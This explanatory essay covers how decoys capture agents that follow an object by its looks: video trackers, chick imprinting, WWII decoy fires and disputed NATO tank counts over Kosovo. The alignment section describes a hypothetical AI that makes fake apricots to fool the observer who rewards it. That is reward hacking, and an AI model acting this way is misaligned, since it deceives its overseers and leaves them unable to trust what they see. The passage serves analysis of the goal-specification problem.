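# Goals specified by appearance: how decoys capture agents that follow an object by its looks

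## What it means to identify a goal by how it looks

Many agents have to follow one particular object. A gosling stays close to its mother, and a camera drone films one cyclist among several. Neither can tell directly which object is the right one, so each relies on appearance. A decoy that looks similar enough can therefore take the object's place. How similar the decoy must be, and whether the agent can discover the switch, vary greatly between agents.

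In computer vision, a tracker is software that locates a chosen object in each frame of a video. The word can also mean any agent, whether animal, machine or person, that keeps following or aiming at one chosen object. A robot that follows a person is a convenient first example because engineers have written down every step of what it does.

### Following a person, step by step

Factories and researchers already use robots that follow people, mostly so that nobody has to steer them with a joystick. According to *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026), some of these robots depend on the person wearing or carrying an easily recognisable device, while others use body measurements such as shoulder length and head height. One care robot finds a person's legs with a laser range finder and improves its tracking by matching the colour and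 texture of their clothes.

Suppose a user points such a robot at someone and says "follow that person." *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking* (Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple tracker. The user draws a rectangle around the person in the first frame of video, and the tracker stores that image as its template, which it compares with later frames. In the next frame, it searches a region about four times the person's previous size, centred on the person's last position, and scores every patch in that region for similarity to the template. After a small penalty for large jumps, the patch with the highest score becomes the person's new position. The search region moves there and the process repeats, between 58 and 86 times a second on the hardware of the time. A robot would also drive towards the highest-scoring patch each time.

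Some notation helps here. Call the template t and a candidate x. The score s(x) measures how closely x resembles t. In the tracker of Bertinetto and colleagues,

s(x) = g(φ(t), φ(x)),

where φ is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers, arranged so that similar-looking things lie close together) and g measures how well two embeddings match. Many trackers also have a threshold, a minimum score below which they treat the object as absent. Finally, the margin is the score of the intended object minus the score of its best rival:

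margin = s(object) − highest s(x) among all other candidates.

While the margin is positive, the tracker follows the right person. When the margin turns negative, another candidate has the top score. If the agent then pursues that candidate, it has been captured. It is still competent at pursuit, but it is following the wrong object.

A robot that loses its object, because nothing it sees scores above its threshold, can stop and ask for help. If a decoy captures the robot instead, the match score is high and the path is smooth, so its readings may show nothing wrong. The threshold helps when the person being followed has left the scene and the best remaining candidate is a poor match, but it doesn't protect against a good lookalike. Without a threshold, a tracker that always takes the highest score, however low, will follow whoever is left.

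The margin also changes from frame to frame. When the right person turns, walks into shade or disappears behind a pillar, their score falls without changing anyone else's. *Learning Cascaded Siamese Networks for High Performance Visual Tracking* (2019) describes the result as a map of scores with several peaks, one of which belongs to the target. A tracker that picks the wrong peak begins to drift. A brief mistake can become permanent because the search region now surrounds the wrong person, and the right one may soon be outside it.

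Newer trackers store several images of the target instead of one, which lets them keep following a person who turns around or takes off a hat but also creates a new way for them to fail. SAM2, a video segmentation model from Meta, stores the first frame and the six most recent ones, and it labels those recent frames itself. If it labels the wrong person in them, it then uses that error to identify the target in later frames.

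Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, measured how well trackers cope with lookalikes. From 808 videos in standard tracking benchmarks, they kept those in which at least a third of the frames contained a substantial area resembling the target. That left 180 videos, more than a fifth of the pool, even though none had been staged to deceive a tracker. On this set, TransT, a well-known tracker from 2021, stayed on its target in 68% of frames, and SAM2.1 did so in 89%. The remaining frames include every kind of failure, so their share is an upper limit on how often lookalikes captured the tracker.

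SAM2 produces three candidate outlines for the object in each frame and keeps the one it rates highest. Videnović and colleagues also noticed that shortly before the tracker failed, one of the two rejected outlines often already covered the lookalike. They used this disagreement between outlines as a trigger to store the current frame, with the lookalike correctly marked as background, and the share of frames on target rose to 94%. The trigger worked only when combined with a check that tracking was going well at that moment. Without the check, overall tracking quality was worse than in a version without the trigger, because the tracker also stored frames in which the target was badly outlined.

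### Decoys, camouflage and other ways to defeat a tracker

The lookalikes in those videos were distractors, which resemble the object by chance. A decoy is made to be taken for the object. *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (2023), from DSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes military decoys as alternate targets that protect the real assets. Camouflage changes the object itself so that a tracker doesn't recognise it. The U.S. Army field manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* describes it as obscuring the signs, or signatures, that observers and sensors use to find a unit.

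A decoy raises a rival's score, while camouflage lowers the object's own. Camouflage by itself leads to loss, not capture, but it combines well with a decoy because even a mediocre match can then score higher than the object. If a man swaps his red coat for a grey one, for example, a passing stranger already wearing red may become the best match to the template.

A less obvious method is to make the object resemble its decoys. Weiner and Rocklin (1994), in *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense*, call this antisimulation, as opposed to simulation, where the decoys imitate the real object. They were studying how a defence can tell warheads from decoys, but the logic is general. A complicated object is difficult and often expensive to copy well, but if it can be made to look like something simple, cheap copies will match it. The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures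 to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* makes the same point about warheads disguised as decoys, and calls the approach particularly powerful against interceptors that work above the atmosphere. For the robot, the equivalent would be a celebrity leaving a hotel dressed as a porter, so that no porter has to look like the celebrity. Weiner and Rocklin also describe masking, in which the attacker varies or obscures the appearance of both real objects and decoys so that no measurement separates them reliably.

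Antisimulation and masking target the discriminating feature, a measurable property that differs between the object and its decoys. Even a tracker with excellent sensors can fail if they cannot measure such a feature. Weiner and Rocklin give the example of mass. Warheads and decoys usually differ in mass, but a distant sensor cannot weigh them. It has to estimate mass from other measurements, whose values for warheads and decoys overlap.

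The last method is to flood the tracker with candidates. Even poor copies can work if there are enough of them, because each one is another chance for an unusually high score and the tracker may not have the capacity to examine them all. Weiner and Rocklin describe a case with eleven objects and a precise sensor that has time to examine only five. The defence has to guess about the rest, and performance drops sharply. They propose first measuring every object quickly and roughly to set aside the clear cases, then using the precise sensor on the doubtful ones. The attacker also faces a trade-off, since a fixed payload can hold a few convincing decoys or many flimsy ones.

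### Appearance as evidence and appearance as goal

All of this assumes that following the lookalike is a mistake. Whether the agent itself could treat it as a mistake depends on its goal.

The order "follow the woman in the red coat", given to a robot, has two readings. Usually the speaker cares about the woman and mentions the coat so that the robot can find her. If she takes the coat off, the robot should keep following her. But a clothing designer who wants to see how the coat moves in a crowd might give the same order and want the robot to follow the coat, whoever is wearing it. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), the philosopher Keith Donnellan called these the referential and attributive uses of a description. He gives the example "Bring me the book on the table." If the speaker has a particular book in mind, the order can succeed even if that book is beside the table,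 because the description only serves to pick it out. If the speaker has just heard that there is a book on a prized antique table, the order can succeed only with a book that is actually on the table, because the speaker means whatever book is there.

A similar division applies to agents. For some, appearance is evidence about which thing is the object. Such an agent should choose the candidate most likely to be the object given everything it knows, including s(x). For others, the appearance is the goal itself, so the best candidate is by definition the one with the highest s(x). The parallel with Donnellan is not exact, because only a real book would satisfy his attributive order, while an agent whose goal is an appearance would accept a convincing photograph of one.

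In ordinary conditions the two kinds of agent behave identically. Both follow the woman in the red coat, and a good enough mannequin on wheels captures both. They behave differently once they learn from a reliable source that the figure ahead is a mannequin. The agent that uses appearance as evidence turns around and looks for the woman. The agent whose goal is the appearance itself keeps following, because the mannequin looks the same as before. Better knowledge may help this agent keep up with the mannequin, but it gives the agent no reason to stop.

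Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, describes a version in which the agent makes the decoy. A designer who wants an apricot on a plate trains an agent with a reward that a human observer sends on seeing one there. The training works as long as real apricots are the only way to earn the reward. If the agent later becomes able to easily make fakes that fool the observer, the fakes earn the same reward, even if the agent knows they are fake. A companion article, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, distinguishes goals about sense data from goals about what causes the sense data. Alignment researchers use "the pointing problem" to mean the difficulty of giving an agent the second kind of goal.

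It is a little hard to say whether real trackers treat appearance as evidence of an object's identity or as the goal itself. Bertinetto and colleagues trained their network on pairs of images labeled by whether they showed the same object, so they plainly meant the similarity score as evidence. But the running tracker has only that score. It cannot use the information that the leading candidate is a mannequin, so in practice it behaves as if the appearance were the goal. The memory that Videnović and colleagues added modestly reduces this problem, because it lets the tracker use a fact about a rival (that it is background) that the original template could not supply.

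### One real object among nine decoys

An agent that treats appearance as evidence can improve by checking more. Suppose there is one real object among nine decoys, and a check passes 95% of real objects and 20% of decoys. Across a hundred such scenes, the check passes 95 of the 100 real objects and 180 of the 900 decoys. A candidate that passes is therefore real with probability 95/275, or about 35%, compared with 10% before the check.

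The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(real | pass) = (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275 ≈ 0.35.

Each decoy fails the check four times out of five, but with nine decoys the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many real warheads an attack appears to contain, adding the real warheads that pass to the decoys that pass. Here the sum is 0.95 + 1.8, so a scene with one real object appears to contain almost three on average.

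One response is to make the check stricter, but this also rejects more real objects. Weiner and Rocklin explain why by treating the scores of real objects and decoys as two overlapping bell curves, with the threshold as a line between them. Because the curves overlap, moving the line to exclude more decoys excludes more real objects too. Only a better measurement, one that moves the curves further apart, reduces both errors at once. If the scores in this example follow two such curves of equal width, a threshold strict enough to pass only 5% of decoys would reject about 20% of real objects. A candidate that passes would then be real with probability 64%.

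A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Of the 95 real objects and 180 decoys that passed the first check, about 90 real objects and 36 decoys also pass the second. The probability that a candidate is real rises to 90/126, or about 71%, and the agent loses the real object only one time in ten. A third independent check of the same quality would raise the probability to about 92%.

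The second check removes four-fifths of the remaining decoys only if the two checks are independent, so that passing the first does not change a decoy's chance of passing the second. A decoy maker who knows about both checks has good reason to copy both features. In that case all 180 decoys that passed the first check also pass the second, and the probability stays at about 35%, or falls to 33% if the second check still rejects one real object in twenty. Wilkening makes a related point about what is called common mode failure in missile defence. If the defence has misclassified a warhead as a decoy, having more interceptors does not help, because the same error affects every shot. For the robot, checking the colour of a coat and then its texture is of little use against someone who has bought the same coat. Checking the coat and then the way its wearer walks is harder to beat, because the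 impostor has to copy the walk separately.

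## Goslings and chicks that follow the first thing they see

A gosling hatches without knowing what its mother looks like, and it has to learn to recognize her within a day or two. It learns the appearance of something it sees moving nearby, a process biologists call filial imprinting. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, describes how a young bird learns an object's features simply by seeing it and afterwards approaches that object in preference to others.

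The person-following robot gets its template from a user, but a gosling gets its template from what it sees shortly after hatching. If it sees a box then, the box becomes the template. From then on the box gets the highest score, and the gosling treats its real mother like any other bird. The box does not have to look much like her, because the gosling has no memory of her to compare it with when it first sees the box.

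### What Spalding and Lorenz saw

Douglas Spalding, a British naturalist, hatched chicks in a dark bag or put small hoods over their heads before their eyes opened, so that he could choose what they saw first. In *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals* (Spalding, 1902), a reprint of an 1873 article, he reported that chicks will follow any moving object as soon as they can walk. Guided by sight alone, they were as ready to follow a duck or a human as a hen. They were more selective about sound. Spalding took nine chicks out of the dark and placed them nine or ten feet from a box with a hen inside. They had never heard a hen before, but all nine went to the box when she called. In a farmyard, the call can lead a chick to the right animal, which the chick then follows by instinct.

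A chick's age when its hood came off also mattered. Three chicks that wore their hoods until they were nearly four days old fled from Spalding and beat against the window. He thought they would have run towards him if the hoods had come off a day earlier.

The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made this phenomenon famous and chose the English word "imprinting" for it. In *The Companion in the Bird's World* (Lorenz, 1937), he argued that it differs from ordinary learning because it happens only during a short period, a few hours for a young partridge, and because the result is "totally irreversible". He described a greylag gosling that he kept away from other geese for over a week, until it reliably followed people. He then gave it to a turkey hen, who kept it warm for two weeks. The gosling followed her when Lorenz was out of sight but left her whenever he walked past. Once it needed less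 warmth, it moved to his front door and waited for a human to come out. One gosling is weak evidence that imprinting is totally irreversible, and later experiments on chicks do not support that claim.

### How to measure what a chick is following

Many of those experiments use a running wheel. The chick runs towards an object, the wheel turns without bringing it any closer, and a counter records the turns in each direction. The preference score is

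score = turns towards the training object / all turns,

so 50% means no preference. Other laboratories let the chick walk about between two screens and record how much of its time it spends near each.

Chicks have imprinted on coloured balls, boxes, plastic cylinders, stuffed hens and shapes on a computer monitor. Their preference scores are often modest, though, and an average of 65% can count as a clear attachment. Such chicks follow their object much less consistently than a software tracker that selects one candidate in every frame.

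### What attracts a chick before it has learned anything

Chicks have some visual preferences from the start. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, hatched chicks in darkness and tested them within 14 hours. The first thing each chick saw was one large square on one screen and five small squares, with the same total area, on another. When all the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went to the large one first. When they were all yellow, the chicks showed no clear preference, and 22 of 62 never left the middle of the arena.

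Colour mattered more than size. Chicks that could choose between one large red square and five small yellow ones spent 85% of their time near either screen with the red square. With the colours swapped, they spent 72% of it with the small red squares. Freeland and colleagues also found that hens of the red junglefowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken, have darker, redder heads than the chicks. A liking for large red things would therefore draw a chick towards its mother and away from its siblings, which hatch at about the same time and which it can also imprint on.

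Chicks also have an unlearned preference for heads, though it needs some stimulation to emerge. Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, played music to day-old chicks in the dark and tested them a day later, before they had any visual experience. Given a stuffed hen and a box covered in small pieces of another hen's skin, the chicks directed 63% of their running towards the intact hen. To test for the head specifically, the study used two stuffed ducks, one with cardboard over its wings and the other with cardboard over its head. Ten of 11 chicks preferred the duck with the visible head.

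The same comparison with stuffed polecats, which prey on chickens, produced an even split. This result is hard to interpret because the groups contained only 10 to 14 birds and fear of the polecat may have cancelled out the attraction of its head. An earlier experiment by Johnson and Horn had found no preference between a stuffed hen and a stuffed polecat. Whatever explains the polecat results, the chicks' inborn detector is crude enough to respond to a duck.

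### Superstimuli

A detector that depends on a few features may respond more strongly to an artificial object that exaggerates them than to the real thing. Such an object is called a superstimulus. The classic example involves herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food. In 1950 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen, a colleague of Lorenz, working with Albert Perdeck, reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

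In Tinbergen's early tests of spot colour with gull chicks, black did better than red. He blamed his procedure, because the chicks had seen the red-spotted model more often than the others, and he adjusted the figures. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the tests in 2009, and their results supported the adjustment. They were studying spot colour, so they did not re-test the rod.

Lorenz compared a trigger of this kind to a lock, which should be as simple as possible but still unlikely to open by accident. A tick will try to bite anything that smells of butyric acid and is about 37°C. Lorenz's tame jackdaws attacked anyone who held a jackdaw, and once attacked him for carrying a wet black bathing suit. In the wild, almost nothing except a captured jackdaw is black, glistening and dangling from another creature's grip. But a person who knows the trigger can imitate it, as anglers do when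 they catch pike with a moving piece of tin.

It is less clear whether imprinting has its own superstimuli. Freeland and colleagues did not test their red square against a hen. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) compared a rotating, illuminated red box with a rotating stuffed junglefowl, and chicks ran more towards the fowl throughout training.

### How long a box can replace a hen

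Cherepov and colleagues used 125 chicks, each about a day old at the start. Chicks in a running wheel saw either the box or the fowl, in one 40-minute session or three. Recorded hen calls played during training, so the chicks that saw the box also heard a hen.

Ten minutes after training, chicks trained on the box preferred it more strongly than chicks trained on the stuffed fowl preferred the fowl. By the next day, the preference for the box had fallen to the same level as the preference for the fowl, which had held steady. Some of the chicks that had trained for two hours then spent 40 minutes with the other object. The box had only a temporary effect on chicks trained first on the fowl, which still directed 67% of their running towards the fowl a day later. Chicks trained first on the box directed 48% of their running towards the box by then, which showed no preference for either object.

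Experiments with brain lesions help explain the difference. Chicks store what they learn during imprinting in a forebrain region called the intermediate and medial mesopallium. McCabe reviews experiments in which researchers destroyed this region. The chicks lost their preference for a box or cylinder, but only part of their preference for a stuffed junglefowl. They could still learn to tell two objects apart in other tasks, so the damage had not simply blinded them.

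One way to put this is that two things attract a chick to an object x:

attraction(x) = s(x) + b(x),

where s(x) is the match to the learned template, as for the robot, and b(x) is the inborn appeal of heads, red things and so on. This is a simplification, but it fits the results. A familiar box has a high s and a low b, so its hold on the chick depends almost entirely on memory. A hen keeps her inborn appeal even if the memory fades or the lesion removes it.

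The length of the first exposure also matters. Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, kept chicks between two monitors and tracked them for six days. After one day with a green shape, chicks given a choice between it and a new shape at first spent 65% of their time near the familiar one, but 52% two days later. Chicks that had spent the day with a blue shape stayed at about 62%. Chicks tend to like blue without training, so inborn appeal again seems to have supported a weak memory. After three days of exposure, the preference was stable for both colours and averaged 69%.

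Lemaire and colleagues also kept chicks with one shape for one day and then with another for two days. When both shapes were available, the chicks spent 63% of their time near the second. Of the 31 chicks tested, three individually preferred the first shape, ten preferred the second, and the rest had no clear preference.

That result contradicts Lorenz's claim that imprinting is "totally irreversible", but the first imprint may persist. McCabe describes experiments in which chicks switched from one object to another and later went back to the first. In one experiment, they did this whichever object came first, so they were not simply returning to the more attractive one. Lorenz's gosling, which left the turkey for his front door, fits this pattern.

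### What the template contains

A chick must recognise its mother from the front, the side and the back, and it cannot work out one view from another, so it has to learn each one. Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, therefore objects to the idea of a single stamp that the word "imprinting" suggests. In an experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks saw a red or a yellow object and could then press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of exposure they worked to see the new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. A brief preference for slight novelty would help a chick learn its mother's other sides.

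Chicks could also mistakenly group different objects together. When researchers alternated two objects every few seconds, chicks later found it harder to learn to tell them apart than if the objects had alternated every half hour. The chicks seem to have treated the two objects as one, as they would two views of the same hen. Video trackers that store several recent images also risk treating different objects as the same target.

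The template can also be more abstract than a set of views. In 2016 Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik showed ducklings a moving object made of two parts that either matched or differed in shape or in colour. After about half an hour of exposure, the ducklings chose between two new objects, one with matching parts and one with non-matching parts. They tended to follow the one with the familiar relation, even though they had never seen its parts before. A decoy can therefore attract such a duckling by copying the relation between the original's parts without copying their colours or shapes.

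### Byrnes's sketch of the mechanism

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety partly through neuroscience, uses imprinting as a practice problem. In his view, a bird learns its visual concepts from scratch, so its genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent its mother. They must still somehow make it want to follow her. Byrnes (2025), in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, suggests the following solution:

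1. A simple inborn image processor, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, detects anything roughly mother-like in view.
2. During a critical period, which Byrnes puts at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, each detection sends a training signal to a separate, learned recogniser. The signal adjusts the recogniser so that whatever the gosling is seeing gets a high score.
3. After the critical period, the training signal stops permanently and the recogniser keeps its settings.
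4. The recogniser's output then controls a reward for being near the object, looking at it, and planning to get near it.

On this account, a boot can capture a gosling even though the gosling's learned recogniser identifies the boot accurately, because the inborn detector mislabelled the boot as a mother. Once training stops, nothing the gosling learns about boots can correct the mistake. The boot's appearance was at first evidence of a mother, but it is now the gosling's goal.

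Byrnes finds the sketch plausible but says he has not "read the literature deeply enough to know if it's correct". The chick experiments support its first half. Chicks have a crude inborn detector, and the lesions show that the learned memory is at least partly separate from it.

The claim that imprinting stops permanently has less support, because chicks can imprint on a second object and even a third. Bateson also argues that experience ends the sensitive period, rather than an internal clock. A chick that knows its surroundings avoids strange objects, so it has little chance to learn about them. If forced contact reduces this avoidance, the chick can form a new preference. But Spalding's hooded chicks fled from him after seeing almost nothing, so age may also play a part.

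The sketch would fit chicks better if learning slowed down instead of stopping, and if the inborn detector kept influencing behaviour. Byrnes himself allows for the second possibility. Geese may be more rigid than chickens, and Lorenz's gosling is some evidence that they are.

### Cannell's proxy matching

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) treats imprinting as a case of a more general process he calls correlation-guided proxy matching. An older, mostly hardwired part of the brain contains a rough detector, the proxy, for some concept. A newer part learns a much better representation of the same concept, but in a place that the genes could not specify in advance. Because the two tend to be active at the same time, the old circuit can use this correlation to find the learned representation and connect to it, and the learned representation can then guide behaviour.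 If a young animal's surroundings are too unlike those of its ancestors, the proxy may connect to the wrong thing, and Cannell cites imprinting as an example of this failure.

He thinks the same process may explain how fear, lust and love become attached to learned concepts. He also proposes using it in AI. A proxy would locate the part of a trained system that represents what other agents want, and designers would then connect that part to the system's own goals. The chick evidence makes the two-part structure credible for one instinct in one kind of bird, but it is weak evidence about love.

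Another objection is that somebody must still supply the proxy. Evolution had a very long time to fit the chick's detector to hens. An engineer would need a program that can recognise, at least roughly, what other people want, and would need it before the AI has learned that concept. Cannell proposes training some early agents in a simulated world, finding the relevant circuit with tools for inspecting neural networks, and reusing it as the proxy for later agents. But somebody has to identify the right circuit, and it must still respond to the right things outside the simulation. Machine-learning researchers have since studied a version of this difficulty as the ungrounded alignment problem.

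### Why a crude detector is enough in a nest

The chick's detector works because of where the chick is. The check described earlier, which passed 95% of real objects and 20% of decoys, was right only 35% of the time when nine out of ten candidates were decoys. Suppose instead that nine out of ten things that might attract a newly hatched chick are its mother. The same check is now right about 98% of the time:

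(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.855 / 0.875 ≈ 0.98.

The detector is no better than before, but it has far fewer chances to be wrong. Real nests probably favour the mother at least as strongly. Bateson notes that chicks and ducklings spend most of the daylight hours of their first day underneath her. Her call also helps, as does the preference for large red things, since the most likely rivals are small yellowish siblings. The detector only has to be good enough to start the learning. The learned template can then be far more specific, which matters because adult birds may attack young that are not their own.

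In an incubator or a laboratory, the mother is absent, so every object a chick or gosling might follow is the wrong one. A better detector would help only if it could reject them all, and chicks are not that selective. According to Bateson, a chick kept alone can become familiar with the walls of its cage and then avoid anything new.

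## Dummy tanks and decoy fires against human observers

A bomber crew knows what it wants to hit and, unlike a newly hatched chick shown a box, has reason to suspect that an enemy is trying to deceive it. To the crew, appearance is only evidence of a target, and they can look for more evidence. At night or from several kilometres up, though, there may not be much more to find.

In the First World War, British officers noticed that German airships tended to drop their bombs at the first cluster of lights their crews saw. Wisniewski, Pringle and colleagues report in *Multi-disciplinary site investigations of WW2 Allied aerial bombing decoy sites* that the Admiralty considered laying out false lights to imitate towns but did not pursue the idea. Britain took it up again in 1939.

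### Britain's decoy airfields and fires

Colonel John Turner, who had supervised the expansion of Britain's military airfields, began by building false ones. The daytime version was a grass field with dummy aircraft, five or six miles from the real airfield. The night version consisted mostly of lights, because a crew searching for an airfield in blacked-out countryside could see little else. Flares and lamps marked a runway, and car headlamps imitated aircraft moving along the ground.

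The decoy fires exploited the way German bombers worked together. Radio beams led the crews towards a target, but in poor weather the leading aircraft still had to start fires to guide the others. Captured airmen said they had orders to drop incendiary bombs on any fire they saw. Most crews in a raid therefore took a large fire in roughly the right place to be the target.

This made the decoy maker's job much easier, because a steelworks is hard to copy but a burning steelworks at night looks a lot like any other big fire. The German pathfinders had accidentally made the real target easier to imitate, which hurt their own side. Missile designers do the same thing deliberately, and to their own side's advantage, when they disguise a warhead as a simple decoy.

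After the raid on Coventry in November 1940, which killed 554 people, Turner received orders to protect cities as well. His department called the new sites "Special Fire", or SF, which soon became "Starfish". Operators lit the fires by remote switch from a shelter. They used several kinds of fire because towns don't burn evenly. Some burned for a long time, some produced sudden bursts of tall flame, and one added a vivid yellow. Later sites also had dim lights that imitated badly blacked-out houses, working factories and the glow of locomotives.

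Turner's department placed the sites along the paths of the German beams, so a crew that checked a fire's position by radio would often find it in the right place. The decoy makers had arranged for the beam and the fire to agree, so the two were not the separate pieces of evidence they appeared to be.

The official counts for these sites are not entirely consistent. Keele University's *First study of its kind sheds new light* reports that 237 Starfish sites protected 81 towns, cities and other targets by the end of the war, and estimates that about 968 tons of bombs were dropped on the decoys. For the night-time dummy airfields, Kent Archaeological Society's *Discovering Kent’s wartime airfields that never were* gives 859.65 tonnes in 521 attacks. Wisniewski and colleagues also report 521 night attacks, with about 900 tonnes, but their count includes 173 attacks on sites with fires or imitation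 town and factory lights. The tallies may overlap, so it is not safe to add them up. The daytime airfields drew 47 attacks and 117 tonnes, although most raids took place at night.

Wisniewski and colleagues cite an estimate by the historian Colin Dobinson that all the decoys together diverted 5% of the German bombing effort. Some of the underlying figures come from the Air Ministry, which was assessing its own decoys. The Ministry could count craters reliably because the bombs fell on British fields, but it could not tell from a crater why a crew had released its bombs there, and some crews were probably lost or simply missed. The prisoners' account of their orders is better evidence that the fires worked as intended.

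None of these sources gives a price for a site. Each site needed fuel, a concrete-roofed shelter and a crew whose job was to attract bombs. The bombs were ordinary, so the benefit came mainly from protecting what they would otherwise have hit. Each fire had to be convincing only during the raid, because the bombs had already been dropped by the time a photograph could show a scorched field the next day. It is hard to know how long the decoys would have kept fooling the Germans, because the raids dwindled after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941.

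### What pilots could see over Kosovo

In spring 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end the country's campaign against the Albanian population of Kosovo. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles in woods and villages and put out dummies. In *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed*, Dejevsky (2000) described imitation guns made of logs on lorry wheels and a false bridge made of plastic sheeting.

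A log is easy to tell from a gun up close, but pilots usually stayed above 10,000 feet, out of reach of most anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-launched missiles. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes searching for targets by eye and with stabilised binoculars on 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. At that distance, a pilot sees mainly a vehicle's outline, which a decoy can easily copy.

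NATO knew about the dummies by May 1999, when The Christian Science Monitor's *Serbs' bunker history helps them stand up to bombs* quoted military sources at NATO headquarters on cardboard tanks and false aircraft. But this knowledge did not help a pilot tell whether a particular tank was real. Haun says that pilots often didn't worry much about the difference and bombed whatever they found. If the target disappeared when struck, it had probably been a decoy.

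This policy can be perfectly sensible. Let p be the probability that a target is real, V the value of destroying a real one, and C the cost of the weapon. Ignoring other costs, an attack is worthwhile if

p × V > C.

In the earlier example with nine decoys, a candidate that passed one check was real 35% of the time. A pilot should still attack it if a tank is worth more than about three bombs. Haun therefore objects to treating every bombed dummy as proof that a pilot was naive. Some waste is acceptable when targets are rare and bombs are plentiful.

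The calculation leaves out the people near the target. On 12 May 1999, Haun was looking for armour near the town of Viti, where intelligence had reported Serbian tanks. He saw a long metal building, freshly dug earth banks of the kind that protect tanks, and muddy tracks leading from the banks to the building. Another pair of A-10s had hit Serbian vehicles in a similar building the day before, and their pilots had reported an odd yellowish-green smoke. The same smoke appeared after Haun and two Turkish aircraft bombed the building, and for 11 years he believed he had destroyed tanks.

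In 2010 he visited the farm. The tanks had been there, as the tracks suggested, but they had left the day before the attack. The owners had then moved 60 sheep, a tractor and a car into the barn. The couple were in the attached house when the first bomb hit, and survived. Nobody had set out to deceive him, so the barn was a distractor. His clues were all accurate, but they were evidence of where the tanks had been earlier. The smoke had seemed to confirm the strike, but a barn full of sheep could also produce it.

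Haun had a better result on 8 April, when a Predator drone spotted a small armoured convoy and he identified it by eye. He hit what looked like a self-propelled gun and saw a secondary explosion. Villagers later confirmed both the vehicle and the explosion. A convoy that moves and explodes when hit is much harder to fake than a stationary one.

### How many tanks did NATO hit?

Four counts of Yugoslav losses in Kosovo circulated after the war. *Disjointed War*, a 2002 RAND study, and Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) both compare several of them.

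| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 10 June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav commander, 16 June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, from a NATO ground survey, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the difference comes from definitions. The Pentagon and NATO rows count self-propelled guns as tanks because they look like tanks from the air. The ground survey found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns, or 26 tanks by NATO's definition. NATO's 93 were vehicles "successfully struck", which a British minister told Parliament meant destroyed or damaged (Hansard, 2000). The Pentagon did not specify on its slide whether the vehicles it counted were destroyed, damaged or merely attacked, but the defence secretary, William Cohen, spoke of "destroying" more than a third of the armoured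 vehicles.

The rest of the dispute is about the 67 tanks and guns that NATO counted as struck but could not find. NATO said the Yugoslav army had taken them away. Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) points out that when the survey team arrived in July, the freshest site was already four weeks old and some were three months old. *True Blue* adds that the Yugoslavs had about a hundred heavy transporters that could move the vehicles. Rebecca Grant, who wrote it, had consulted for the Air Force on its analysis of the war. Villagers also told Haun that someone had towed damaged vehicles away.

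But the survey team found no drag marks. *Disjointed War* argues that the Yugoslavs had few heavy transporters and little reason to expose them to air attack to recover scrap. A pilot had described B-52s destroying "quite a few vehicles" around Mount Pastrik, but a thorough search there found no wreckage. Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reports that NATO officers recorded 250 undamaged tanks leaving in the first stage of the withdrawal alone.

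NATO accepted a claimed hit only if at least one source besides the pilot's report supported it, and 55% of the accepted hits had exactly one such source. In Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000), Newsweek's John Barry wrote that for just over four in ten of these, that source was a satellite that had detected the flash of a bomb. If so, a flash was the only support for the pilot's report in more than a fifth of all accepted hits. A bomb flashes whether it hits a tank, a wooden dummy or an empty field, so detecting the flash does not change the probability that the target was real. Stephen Aubin, arguing the other side in the same exchange, said that where there was only one extra source, it was strong enough to remove all doubt, but a flash alone plainly is not.

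Barry and Aubin also disagreed about which weapons NATO had used. Barry counted 956 munitions sent against the claimed tanks, only 40 of them precision-guided. Aubin credited precision weapons with 81.7% of the tank kills, which would be about 76 of the 93, nearly twice the number of precision-guided weapons Barry counted.

Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations provide a rough outside check. The government declared 1,025 tanks in January 1999 and 1,016 a year later, a fall of nine. These figures are clearly not exact, since NATO found 14 wrecked tanks, though Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard Tank Trick* says that some of the bombed equipment was obsolete and may not have been on the list. The second count could also include tanks that NATO damaged and the army repaired. Even so, the figures are very hard to reconcile with 120 tanks destroyed. Most likely, NATO wrecked a few dozen vehicles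 and damaged an unknown number of others.

Dummies explain surprisingly little of this. The Independent reported what became of the 181 strikes that pilots had claimed on tanks and self-propelled guns:

- 26 had left wrecks that the team found.
- 67 had support from other sources.
- 19 were repeat reports of the same hit.
- 60 were impossible to confirm.
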